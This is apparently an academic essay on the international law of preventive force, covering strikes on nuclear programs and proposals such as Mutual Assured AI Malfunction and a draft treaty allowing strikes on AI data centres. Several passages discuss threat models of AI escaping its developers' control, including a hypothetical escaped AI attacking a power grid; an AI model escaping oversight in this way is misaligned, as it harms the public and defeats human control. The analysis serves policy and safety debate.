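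Governments had responded in much the same way to the 2018 strikes on Syria. Magi describes a survey of how 133 states reacted. Few called the strikes lawful, few called them unlawful, and many supported them without giving any legal ground. Many governments apparently want to welcome the result of a strike without accepting a rule that would allow future strikes.

### Why the right has not emerged

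No government has claimed a right of forcible counterproliferation. Israel came closest with the Begin doctrine, and Magi argues that its silence over al-Kibar should not be taken as a change of mind, since it never withdrew the doctrine. That is a fair reading of 2007, but in August 2025 Israel's foreign ministry expressly denied that Israel had acted only to stop Iran from acquiring a weapon. Israel, which has the most to gain from such a right, has therefore declined to rely on it. The State Department also described the 2026 attack as part of an old war. By pleading self-defence, both governments implied that they needed an exception the Charter already recognises.

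Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton make a related objection in Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). They write that a state can change custom by breaking a rule, but only to establish a new rule that applies to everyone. The attackers of 2026 proposed no rule that they would let other states use against them. Dannenbaum and Hamilton also think the attackers would not have won nine votes on the Security Council even without a veto. Cohen and Shany had already partly answered this objection by observing that both attackers justified themselves in the traditional language of international law, which suggests that they wanted to revise the system rather than leave it. But a government that wants to revise a rule has to say what the new rule should be.

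The ban on force is also harder to change than an ordinary customary rule. The International Commission of Jurists' *Iran/United States* (2025), a statement by a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers, describes the ban as a peremptory norm. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, only a later norm of the same standing, accepted by the international community of states as a whole, can modify a peremptory norm. That is why Gill, in his Lieber Institute article, requires the agreement of all states or an overwhelming majority. A right that 120 states reject cannot meet that standard, even if some of them signed the Movement's statement without much conviction.

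Supporters of first strikes could argue that the standard does not apply because a wider reading of self-defence changes only the scope of the exception and leaves the ban intact. This might help the last-window argument, which is at least an interpretation of imminence. It cannot help forcible counterproliferation, which does not require an expected attack. Supporters could also argue that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory, as the International Law Commission worded it in its 2022 list of such norms, and that a limited raid falls short of aggression. But the General Assembly called the raid on Osirak, which destroyed one building, aggression.

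### Unlawful but excusable

Gill would tolerate some unlawful strikes, but only if there was no real prospect of a settlement and the force went no further than the emergency required. An independent commission on Kosovo had made the idea that illegal force can be legitimate famous in 2000, when it called NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia illegal but legitimate.

His example of Cuba in 1962 meets the condition about force much better than the one about negotiation. The United States stopped ships instead of bombing the missile sites. Within a week the Soviet Union agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade the island. This shows that a settlement was possible, and the limited use of force left time to reach it. If a strike destroys its target on the first night, the other side has nothing left to concede in exchange for restraint.

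Kosovo is a poor comparison for a different reason, which is that NATO said it was protecting civilians from ethnic cleansing, not removing a weapon. Dannenbaum and Hamilton argue that the attackers of 2026 cannot use that justification, because they did not say their mission was to prevent atrocities or limit their force to that purpose. Dannenbaum and Hamilton also cite an early estimate that the war had killed at least 1,205 civilians.

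Gill's conditions describe when governments ought to be lenient, but they do not match how governments reacted to the four strikes. The two raids on single reactors used the least force, though Israel had not exhausted diplomacy in either case. The 2025 war fits neither condition well. The 2026 war fits them worst, because the attackers killed Iran's head of state while more talks were scheduled. Under these conditions, Osirak would have drawn some sympathy and the 2026 attack almost none. Instead, the Council condemned Osirak unanimously, while Canada and Australia endorsed the 2026 attack within hours.

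Magi raises a practical difficulty with any test of this kind. To call a strike legitimate, a government has to judge beforehand that it will do less harm than inaction. Bombing a plant that holds radioactive or chemical material may spread the contamination the attacker wanted to prevent. The success of one strike is also weak evidence about the next, because each facility and each enemy is different. A cautious government could still make a rough estimate, as Israel did when it chose to hit Osirak before the reactor started, but it would be judging its own plan.

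An excuse does not change the law, because a government that pleads one admits the breach. The Security Council can sometimes resolve the breach by approving the use of force afterwards. Cohen and Shany note that it did this in the 1990s for interventions by a West African force in Liberia and Sierra Leone. It has never retroactively approved a strike on a weapons program.

### A return to self-preservation

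Cohen and Shany also suggest that states are reviving a doctrine older than the Charter. In the nineteenth century, many lawyers held that a state's right to survive came before its obligations. Governments used this right to justify preventive attacks, interventions in neighbouring countries and even the suppression of unrest abroad that might spread. The usual account is that the Caroline test limited the doctrine and the Charter replaced it, leaving the protection of threatened states to the Security Council. Cohen and Shany think the doctrine survived the Charter and returns when a state faces destruction and the Council does nothing.

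Supporters of the last-window argument find support in the International Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The judges said they could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The passage helps the argument less than it seems to, because the Court was asking which weapons a state could use in self-defence, not whether fear for its survival allowed it to act before it had a right of self-defence.

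The thesis is plausible as an account of Israel's motives. Israeli officials spoke of survival in 2025, and Iran's leaders had given them ample reason to. It fits the United States poorly, because Iran could not destroy the United States, and Waltz relied on past attacks and regional threats. Neither government has claimed a legal right of self-preservation.

Khachatryan reaches a similar conclusion without basing it on survival. He thinks both sides in 2026 were practising an older kind of self-help, in which each state defends its own interests because no one else will, and the Charter survives "only as vocabulary". He notes that Iran attacked countries that had not attacked it and charged ships for passage through the strait it had closed. The United States used its blockade of Iranian ports as a bargaining chip, although self-defence permits force only to stop an attack. Chatham House's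 *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) similarly describes a world in which deference to international law no longer decides whether states use force.

Much of this is true, but the vocabulary of self-defence still has some effect. Because the attackers claimed self-defence, lawyers could ask which attack they were defending against, and Rubio had to abandon his answer. Britain at first refused to help with the strikes on legal grounds. An openly proclaimed right of self-preservation would remove such questions, because each government would judge its own danger.

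Both sides could also invoke an exception for threats to a state's survival. Iran could say that Israel, which many people believe has nuclear weapons and which has now bombed it in two wars, threatens its survival. Dannenbaum and Hamilton add that the states in most danger of extinction, such as Ukraine and Taiwan, depend for protection on other countries' willingness to defend the existing ban on the use of force. Cohen and Shany, who also fear abuse, would rather have international institutions deal with serious threats before a state feels it must act alone.

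### What to expect of the next strike

These views lead to different predictions. If a right of forcible counterproliferation is emerging, the next attacker should claim it openly, and some governments outside its alliances should accept the claim even if they dislike the attacker. If states apply Gill's conditions, they will tolerate a small raid after talks have collapsed and condemn a large campaign launched during them. If self-preservation is returning, talks and restraint will matter little to a government that thinks it faces destruction, and its enemy will probably justify retaliation on the same grounds.

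The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that an attacker will plead self-defence or claim to be continuing an unfinished war, friendly states will support its aim without discussing the law, and the Non-Aligned Movement will condemn the strike. It also suggests that the Security Council will condemn the strike only if no permanent member protects the attacker. This leaves the rule formally unchanged but unevenly enforced, which is dangerous for a state that has few friends and a facility suspected of making weapons.

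An American attack on Pickaxe Mountain would do little to show which account is right, because almost all of them predict a mild Western response. A better test would be a strike by a state Western governments distrust on a friendly state's program. One example would be Iran bombing an enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia and saying it feared a Saudi bomb. If there were a customary right to destroy such programs, Iran would have it as much as Israel. Canada and Australia would almost certainly call the attack aggression, and under current law they would be right.

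## Arguments for a right to stop an AI project by force

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect governments to treat a rival's AI project much as Israel treated Osirak, and a few argue that governments should be entitled to. They fear a project that would produce superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one. Developers train the most capable AI systems in large data centres full of specialised chips, and another state could attack these as it could a reactor. Most of these writers predict what governments will do or recommend a strategy. The clearest appeal to Article 51 is in a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

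### Why a lead in AI could frighten other states

The best-known prediction is by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems that carry out AI research on their own could improve so fast that one state's small lead would become enormous.
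2. If the leading state kept control of the resulting AI, it could dominate every other state.
3. If it lost control, the AI itself would endanger every state.
4. States do not wait quietly while a rival's project threatens their survival.

They conclude that rivals will disable such a project before it succeeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of development would fit into a year. They call this process an intelligence recursion. The state that completed it first might learn to find every enemy submarine or build an impenetrable missile shield, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it.

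Political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Similarly, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that an attack that disabled most of a country's arsenal could still leave it with dozens of warheads for retaliation. Rendall and colleagues think even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, which may well be true but explains an attack better than it justifies one.

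The danger of losing control has no close counterpart in the nuclear cases. Blum had to show that Iraq was hostile, because an Iraqi bomb would threaten Israel only if Iraq chose to use it. An AI that escaped its makers could be as dangerous to their allies as to their enemies, so a government that feared this would not need to prove hostility. Hendrycks and colleagues think that people who start a full-speed recursion will probably lose control of it, and worry that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind. Before the first atomic test, by comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

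Hendrycks and colleagues come very close to the last-window argument when they write that the pursuit of an AI breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". They recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They call such steps "preventive action" and do not suggest that the state building the AI is about to attack anyone, so the term is also legally correct.

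### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to turn this temptation into a deterrent. Under mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, neither side attacked because the other could destroy it in return. Under their parallel, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), no state tries to reach superintelligence alone because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The threatened responses escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and then strikes on data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think strikes are probably unnecessary. They describe MAIM as the default, because large data centres are hard to defend and rivals can already disrupt them.

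Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if "any rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", which is a low threshold for attack. This may be right as a forecast, but it would make a poor legal standard, because the International Court refused in the Nicaragua case to leave necessity to a state's own judgment. Article 2(4) also bans threats of force, so a government that threatens air strikes needs a legal justification even if it never carries them out. Spying would not count as force.

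To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond to particular steps, and to build large data centres far from cities. Governments would also admit inspectors, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary consumer service for a bid for superintelligence. They would agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

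Moving an AI project deep underground would close the window for attacking it, as moving a missile into a tunnel does. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals would probably notice and might attack during construction. If states agreed not to fortify their data centres, the window would stay open and no government would have to strike in a hurry. But each state would have to remain vulnerable to rivals that had announced they might attack it. Iran faced such threats for years, and it put an enrichment plant under a mountain.

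### Whether governments would carry out the threat

Delaney broke the prediction into three claims and gave a rough probability for each. He assumed for simplicity that the United States leads in AI and China wants to stop it, although he thinks Russia may have more reason to attack because it has no other way to compete.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
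| If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent, which is Delaney's estimate of the chance that MAIM will work as its supporters predict. The first two claims matter more for the law on force. Their combined probability is 42 per cent, so on his numbers a damaging Chinese attack is much more likely than an attack that also makes the United States give way. These are one researcher's guesses, and they cover cyberattacks as well as missiles, which he thinks China would be far less likely to use.

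Delaney gives several reasons why China might not attack. It might expect fierce retaliation for a strike on American soil, or think it could copy American advances quickly enough to make a strike unnecessary. The United States could also add computing power little by little, so that no single step seemed to call for an attack. He notes that strikes on another country's civilian AI projects fall far outside present norms, while cyberattacks are already normal. He is describing how governments behave rather than what the law permits, and he allows that accepted strategic thinking can change quickly.

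He could have added that none of the states bombed in 1981, 2007, 2025 or 2026 had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be much riskier.

Burdette and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They set out the variables that push states towards preventive attack, applied them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most mental work, and analysed three scenarios. They thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

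An attack by the leader on a laggard is nearly the opposite of the MAIM story, in which a frightened state attacks the leader, but it fits the history of nuclear weapons better. In all four cases, the attackers were well ahead of the states they bombed. Even the examples Hendrycks and colleagues chose fit this pattern. Russell made his proposal while only the United States had the bomb, and Washington considered attacking the Chinese program before China had tested one. A state that is already ahead can hardly claim that a laggard is about to dominate it, so it has a weaker case for self-defence than the state in the MAIM story. It could say that it feared the laggard would lose control of its AI, but other states could say the same of the leader's project.

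An attacker might also misjudge how advanced its target's AI was. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead. They treat war as one of three dangers of an AI race, along with being overtaken and losing control of the technology. They advise the United States to put safety first and avoid provoking a race, which would reduce a rival's motive to attack.

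### The dispute over coercion

Other critics objected to the threat itself. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive", a phrase that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote and respond to in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The RAND researchers also warned that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early. They doubted that the threat would deter, because a state that gave up its program under pressure would lose about as much as one whose program was sabotaged.

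Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, his colleague at the Center for AI Safety, replied that the charge of coercion "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and that this pursuit can itself be considered "an act of war". They therefore see a threat of sabotage as a proportionate way to preserve some balance of power. They answer the concern about premature attacks by arguing that poor intelligence would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

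Hendrycks and Khoja use the vocabulary of the law on force but do not cite the Charter. "Act of war" is an older and looser idea than the armed attack that Article 51 requires, and a shift in the balance of power against a state is not an armed attack on it. Rehman's description may be correct even if a threat is justified, since a threat to use force in lawful self-defence is still coercive. To prove their point, they would have to show that building the AI amounts to an attack or that an attack is imminent.

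Proponents of MAIM liken it to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". The comparison is apt as strategy, but it does not help establish a legal right to use force. The American legal case relied heavily on Iran's past attacks and did not treat its nuclear work as an act of war. A state worried about a new rival's data centre might have no past attacks to cite.

If the pursuit of dominance were an act of war, the United States could obviously be accused of it too. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US government commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and that President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. Beijing could quote the commission and Trump to justify an attack, though a politician's slogan is weak evidence of a plan to subdue the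 world.

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect opinion to change, as it did with mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But under mutual assured destruction each side threatened to respond to an attack, so the doctrine required no new right to strike first. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works by pre-emption, as they acknowledge, so governments would have to accept a much larger legal change than they did during the Cold War.

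The two sides also disagree about when a state should act. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be warranted once a huge fleet of AIs was designing its successors without human help. David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that, by most projections, it would take months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier red lines once inspections were in place. Abecassis also helped write his institute's proposal, under which states would agree on limits first and use force only to uphold them.

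### A treaty that authorises force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had already called for something similar. In an article for TIME in March 2023, he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI systems. If a country outside the agreement began assembling the chips for such a run, he wrote, the member countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He explained two days later that he was not proposing to use nuclear weapons, though he thought the member countries should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation and announce their intentions clearly in advance so that nobody thought they were bluffing.

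Yudkowsky insisted on the difference between lawful and unlawful force, and defended his proposal as a call for law and a treaty. That defence is harder to apply to a country that never signs. He admitted that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that it would be "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it would strike a non-signatory, but he named Osirak as a precedent. Osirak shows that a state has done such a thing, but it is not a legal precedent, since no treaty authorised the raid and the Security Council unanimously condemned it. He added that without the raid Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Even if he is right, the raid's usefulness would not make it lawful.

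The institute's researchers later drafted the kind of treaty he had in mind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of AI training, track AI chips and restrict some research until developers could build superintelligence safely, perhaps decades from now. The researchers acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for this.

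Scher and colleagues say little about force in their main text. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then turn to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. The main text does not specify those means or give a legal ground for them. Scher and colleagues only compare such action there with past interventions against breaches of arms-control agreements.

An online version of the draft treaty is much more explicit. Article XII allows "Protective Actions", which may include cyber operations, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. It cites states' right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that "self-defence may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A party may act on "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct"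 prohibited work aimed at superintelligence, even if the target has not joined the treaty.

The article also sets limits:

- Force is a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must limit harm to civilians wherever practical.
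- The attacker may not use the action to take territory, change a regime, extract resources or pursue wider military aims.
- It must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop.
- It must stop once the treaty's inspectors certify that the work has ceased, the target gives up the chips, or the attacker itself decides that the threat has abated.
- An Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

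These limits are stricter than the ones the United States and Israel observed in 2026. The public statement resembles an Article 51 letter, but it must also say in advance when the state will stop, which Article 51 does not require. The weakest limit is the requirement to try other measures first. A government that believes its last window is closing will always describe its situation as time-sensitive, so the exception would apply in just the cases where the rule is needed. The review may not be very independent either, because in the plan by Scher and colleagues the council's first members are the United States and China, the states most able to carry out such an attack.

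In Article XII, "imminently" describes the start of forbidden work, not the start of an attack. Sa'ar's 2025 letter had a similar gap. Whether work on an AI could itself meet the legal test of an imminent attack is a separate question.

Between its parties, the treaty might work without settling whether Article 51 covers a strike on an AI project. The parties would have agreed to the limits and promised not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression. That is at least some form of consent, although lawyers would argue about whether a state can consent years in advance to being bombed. A country outside the treaty has not consented, and the parties could not agree to a new exception to the ban on force because the ban is a peremptory norm. The drafters therefore need Article 51 to already cover a strike on such a country.

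The threat to outsiders also gives states a reason to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues call it a positive incentive that members can make and own chips "without a protective response from other states". The Vienna Convention voids any treaty procured by an unlawful threat of force. A reluctant state that signed to protect its data centres could therefore argue later that its signature was invalid, unless Protective Actions were already lawful.

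The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues sets limits that inspectors could measure. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But the training limit is far below anything resembling superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. The drafters set the limit low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training would make an AI dangerous. A breach would therefore not show how close a state was to a dangerous AI.

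Scher and colleagues also considered how much warning other states would have if a country broke the agreement. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving others plenty of time to stop it. The drafters chose instead to keep the chips under inspection so that people could go on using today's AI. They accept that a country that seized its own monitored chips might move quickly and leave others little time to respond.

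## Applying the last-window test to an AI project without a visible milestone

Scher and colleagues worry about a country that breaks an AI treaty faster than others can respond. No such treaty is in force, so a government alarmed by a rival's project today would have to rely on the ordinary law of self-defence. Suppose a company in state B trains a stronger AI model every few months in a handful of large data centres. State A's government fears that one of these models will let B dominate A, or that the company will lose control of one. A's air force can destroy the data centres now but may not be able to later.

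Under Schmitt's last-window test, A's lawyers have to show that B has irrevocably committed itself to an armed attack, that B can carry it out, and that A must act now or lose its ability to defend itself.

### The missing armed attack

In 1981 Blum could at least name the attack he feared, a nuclear strike on Israel. A's lawyers must also name an attack, but neither of A's fears is a good candidate.

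Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* how a country that built AGI first and used it to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons could use its dominance to demand tribute from the rest of the world or annex large parts of it. A war of annexation would be an armed attack. But B's government would have to order that war after the company had succeeded, and a training run is at most a preparation for it.

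Goldstein and Salib add that a country with AGI might want to attack before its rivals build their own. This is probably A's best argument, because it gives B a reason to attack soon. But the United States had a similar reason between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. B's motive is therefore much weaker evidence of a coming attack than a decision to attack would be.

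B also breaks no rule by pulling ahead. The International Court of Justice held in the Nicaragua case that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one. Lubin, in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that the UN Charter, humanitarian law and international criminal law barely regulate how states prepare for war in peacetime, including how they develop military AI. He regards this as a serious gap and thinks military AI may need its own treaty.

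Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, which draws on their 2024 book chapter, that China's development of AI was "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. They thought this ruled out a response in self-defence. AI models have improved enormously since then, but developing a better model still does not amount to an attack.

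A's other fear, that the company will lose control of its AI, involves no human attacker. The harm could be worse than any war, but lawyers usually understand an armed attack as something people do to a state on purpose. In its 2003 judgment on American strikes against Iranian oil platforms, the International Court rejected the American claim of self-defence partly because it saw no proof that whoever laid the mines in the Gulf had meant them for American ships in particular. Similarly, if a badly run reactor in B melted down and the fallout killed thousands of people in A, A could demand compensation but could not bomb B's other reactors.

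A might answer that the AI itself would be the attacker, much as Bethlehem and several governments hold that a terrorist group can be. If an AI had already escaped and was shutting down A's power grid from data centres in B, and B could not stop it, A might well be entitled to strike the data centres. But A would then be responding to an attack in progress and would not need the last-window argument. Before any escape, A has only a forecast that a company will make a terrible mistake, and B's government has as much reason as A's to prevent that mistake.

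### Whose decision counts

Even if A could describe the attack, it would have to show that B had committed itself to carrying it out. The company's directors decide what to train, but only B's government can decide to go to war.

Patell and Guest explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) why a foreign government might ignore this distinction. A state can buy a company's most dangerous capabilities while the company remains independent, and the Pentagon has made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Companies and governments may also grow closer over time. Foreign officials may also see a close tie where none exists. After DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American power, although DeepMind was a London company with an American owner.

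These are good reasons for A to be nervous, but they do not show what B's government intends. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and selling software to an army does not meet that description.

An AI company's relationship with its government can also be close and hostile at once. Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt give an example in *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, published in Just Security. The Trump administration fell out with Anthropic and classified it as a "supply chain risk", but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, intended to keep the company's Claude models in military systems for up to six months. A foreign analyst would have had trouble telling whose plans the company was serving.

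If B nationalised its AI company, A would no longer need to argue that B controls the company. But A would be no closer to proving that B plans to attack, because many peaceful states own arms factories.

### What a general-purpose model can do

Israel's strongest evidence in 2025 was a stock of enriched uranium for which Iran had no convincing civilian use. A's evidence would be B's model, which drafts contracts, tutors children and finds flaws in software. B's army could use that last ability to break into A's networks, but a hospital could use it to protect its own.

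Schmitt requires the capability to carry out the expected attack, and A's lawyers would have to decide what that means for AI. If they mean the ability to help an army fight, B already has it. The Intercept (2026) cites reports that Claude helped American forces speed up their air strikes on Iran. On that reading, almost every state with a modern army would meet the condition. If they mean the ability to disarm a nuclear power, they would have to prove something that nobody has shown to be possible.

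Goldstein and Salib are unsure that it is. The United States, for example, divides its nuclear weapons among missiles, bombers and submarines, and the weapons are not connected to a network that an AI could hack. Better sensors would still be limited by how far a submarine's engine noise carries through churning seawater. A could also make its arsenal harder to disable by letting more people order a launch, or by building a system that fired automatically unless someone kept cancelling it. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous, and A would be right to hesitate. But they would count as alternatives when lawyers asked whether A had to bomb B.

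Goldstein and Salib think that even if nuclear deterrence held, a country with AGI could win more proxy wars. Its rival, A, would lose influence abroad but could still defend its own territory. That loss would be painful, but the right of self-defence does not cover it.

Evidence of preparations directed specifically at A would help its case much more. Lubin counts planting malware in an adversary's networks among the ways states prepare for war. If A caught B's military using the company's models to hide malicious code in A's air defences, it would have evidence of B's intentions that the size of a data centre could not provide.

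### Whether assurances or inspections could still work

A must also show that no peaceful means would prevent the attack, and governments have hardly begun to try them. Patell and Guest consider how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could make public promises that would be damaging to break, or write respect for other states' sovereignty into the rules that govern its models' behaviour. It might also offer what Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make destroying a rival extremely difficult even if a later president wanted to.

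They acknowledge that a promise reassures a rival only if the state making it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A state on the verge of lasting dominance might gain so much that no ordinary penalty would restrain it. Leaders also change, and some may want more power as more comes within reach. A's lawyers could quote these passages to argue that talking to B was pointless.

How hard it is to reassure A depends on how sure A is that the leading state will become dominant. Patell and Guest find assurances hardest to make credible when the rival is certain that dominance is coming. Assurances become much easier if the rival doubts that AI can deliver dominance, that the leading state will get there, or that it would use its power to destroy anyone. A government with such doubts might accept fairly modest assurances, and it could hardly claim to know that an attack was coming. If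 it had no doubts, it might reject every assurance, but it would owe the Security Council an explanation of how it could be so certain about a technology that does not exist yet.

No international agency has the power to inspect AI developers as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, so A could not argue, as Blum did about Osirak, that the inspectors were too weak. A would first have to propose inspections and let B accept or refuse them.

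Watching from outside is a poor substitute for inspections. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that cloud companies move work between sites according to demand, so outsiders can't easily tell what a particular building is processing. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the systems are often opaque "even to providers themselves". A large training run is easier to spot than ordinary cloud work because it needs many more chips and much more power, but A could not tell from the run's power use what the finished model could do. If B refused inspections, A would have a much better case on necessity, but it still could not point to an armed attack.

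### A window that may close in any month

Suppose A somehow proved all of this and had only to show that its last chance had come. Israel could do this for Osirak, at least roughly, because Blum named a month by which the reactor would start. A's experts can describe how their window might close, but not when. The company might copy its best model to places A cannot find, or an AI might begin to improve itself too fast for anyone to react. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts' best guess is a 5 per cent chance of the window closing in any given month.

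The table compares that guess with a reactor that will start in month 12.

| Month | Chance the reactor window closes that month | Chance the AI window closes that month, if still open | Chance, judged from today, that the AI window has closed by the end of that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 6 | 0% | 5% | 26% |
| 12 | 100% | 5% | 46% |
| 24 | Already closed | 5% | 71% |

The AI window has a 0.95 chance of staying open each month. Its chance of staying open for twelve months is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 0.54, so the chance that it closes within a year is about 46 per cent. That is a serious risk, and a minister who waited a year might regret it. But the monthly risk does not change, so if the window is still open after a year, the chance that it closes during the next year is again about 46 per cent.

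Under Schmitt's last-chance condition, A may not strike the reactor in month 1 but may strike it just before start-up. With the AI project, the result depends on what "last" means. If it means that A will have no later chance, the condition is never met, because A always has a 95 per cent chance of still being able to strike next month. If it means only that A might have no later chance, the condition is met every month. Setting a minimum level of risk does not help, because the risk is 5 per cent every month. A minimum of 3 per cent would always allow the strike, and a minimum of 10 per cent would never allow it.

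Schmitt wanted the last-window condition to make states use the available time for diplomacy. When an AI project has no visible milestone, the condition either makes state A wait forever or does not make it wait at all.

The answer also depends on how often A's government reviews its options. The chance that the window closes within five years is about 95 per cent, so a cabinet that met once every five years could say each time that this was almost certainly its last chance. A cabinet that met monthly could never say so about the same project.

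A may not notice when the window closes. If the company copied its model in secret, A's generals could keep planning a strike that had become pointless. By the end of month 14, the window would more likely than not have closed. The risk of a secret copy gives A a reason to act early, but it also weakens the case for any later strike, because A could no longer say that the bombs would probably work.

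Waiting also gives talks, better safeguards or disappointing technology time to make the strike unnecessary. If the chance of that were 10 per cent each month, there would be roughly two chances in three that it happened before the window closed. With those figures A should probably wait, but if the two monthly probabilities were reversed, its strategists would have a reason to strike. The answer would be the same every month, and it would come from comparing two guesses. The law of self-defence was supposed to require more than this kind of calculation, which governments have long used to weigh preventive wars.

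The constant monthly risk of 5 per cent is a simplification. If the risk rose from 1 to 20 per cent as the company's models improved, it would at some point pass whatever threshold a lawyer had chosen. The last-chance condition would then again identify a time to act, but A would have to prove that the risk had risen.

### Whether something else could supply the date

Lawyers who favour contextual imminence could fairly reply to this arithmetic that A does not need a date, because they treat the remaining opportunities to act as only one factor among several. But if those opportunities look the same every month, they cannot help A decide when to strike, and the case rests on the other factors. A could point to a potentially enormous harm but would have little evidence that anyone planned it. The 2002 American strategy would have let A act on that basis, but most governments would not.

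A's lawyers might do better to argue that the window closes when the data centres are dispersed or buried. The United Arab Emirates, for example, is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The project will now probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials are considering air defences and putting some of the buildings underground. (G42, the Emirati firm in charge, said that work was going ahead as planned.) A hostile state could follow such construction by satellite for years, so it would have at least a rough deadline.

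However, the Emiratis were reacting to Iranian drones and missiles. As with Iran's air defences in 2025, the attacker could create the deadline itself, and the deadline would not be evidence that the target intended to attack.

A trained model is also easier to move than a reactor, because it is a file that the company can copy to another country. Klonowska and Schmitt note that destroying one data centre brings only a limited military advantage if others hold copies of the data. A could still set back further training by destroying scarce chips, but this might do nothing about the model it feared most.

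Developers might announce a date. OpenAI rates how dangerous its models could be, and in September 2026 it named GPT-6 Astra as its first to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It also aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's own statement is better evidence than a rival government's suspicion, although the company may exaggerate to impress investors.

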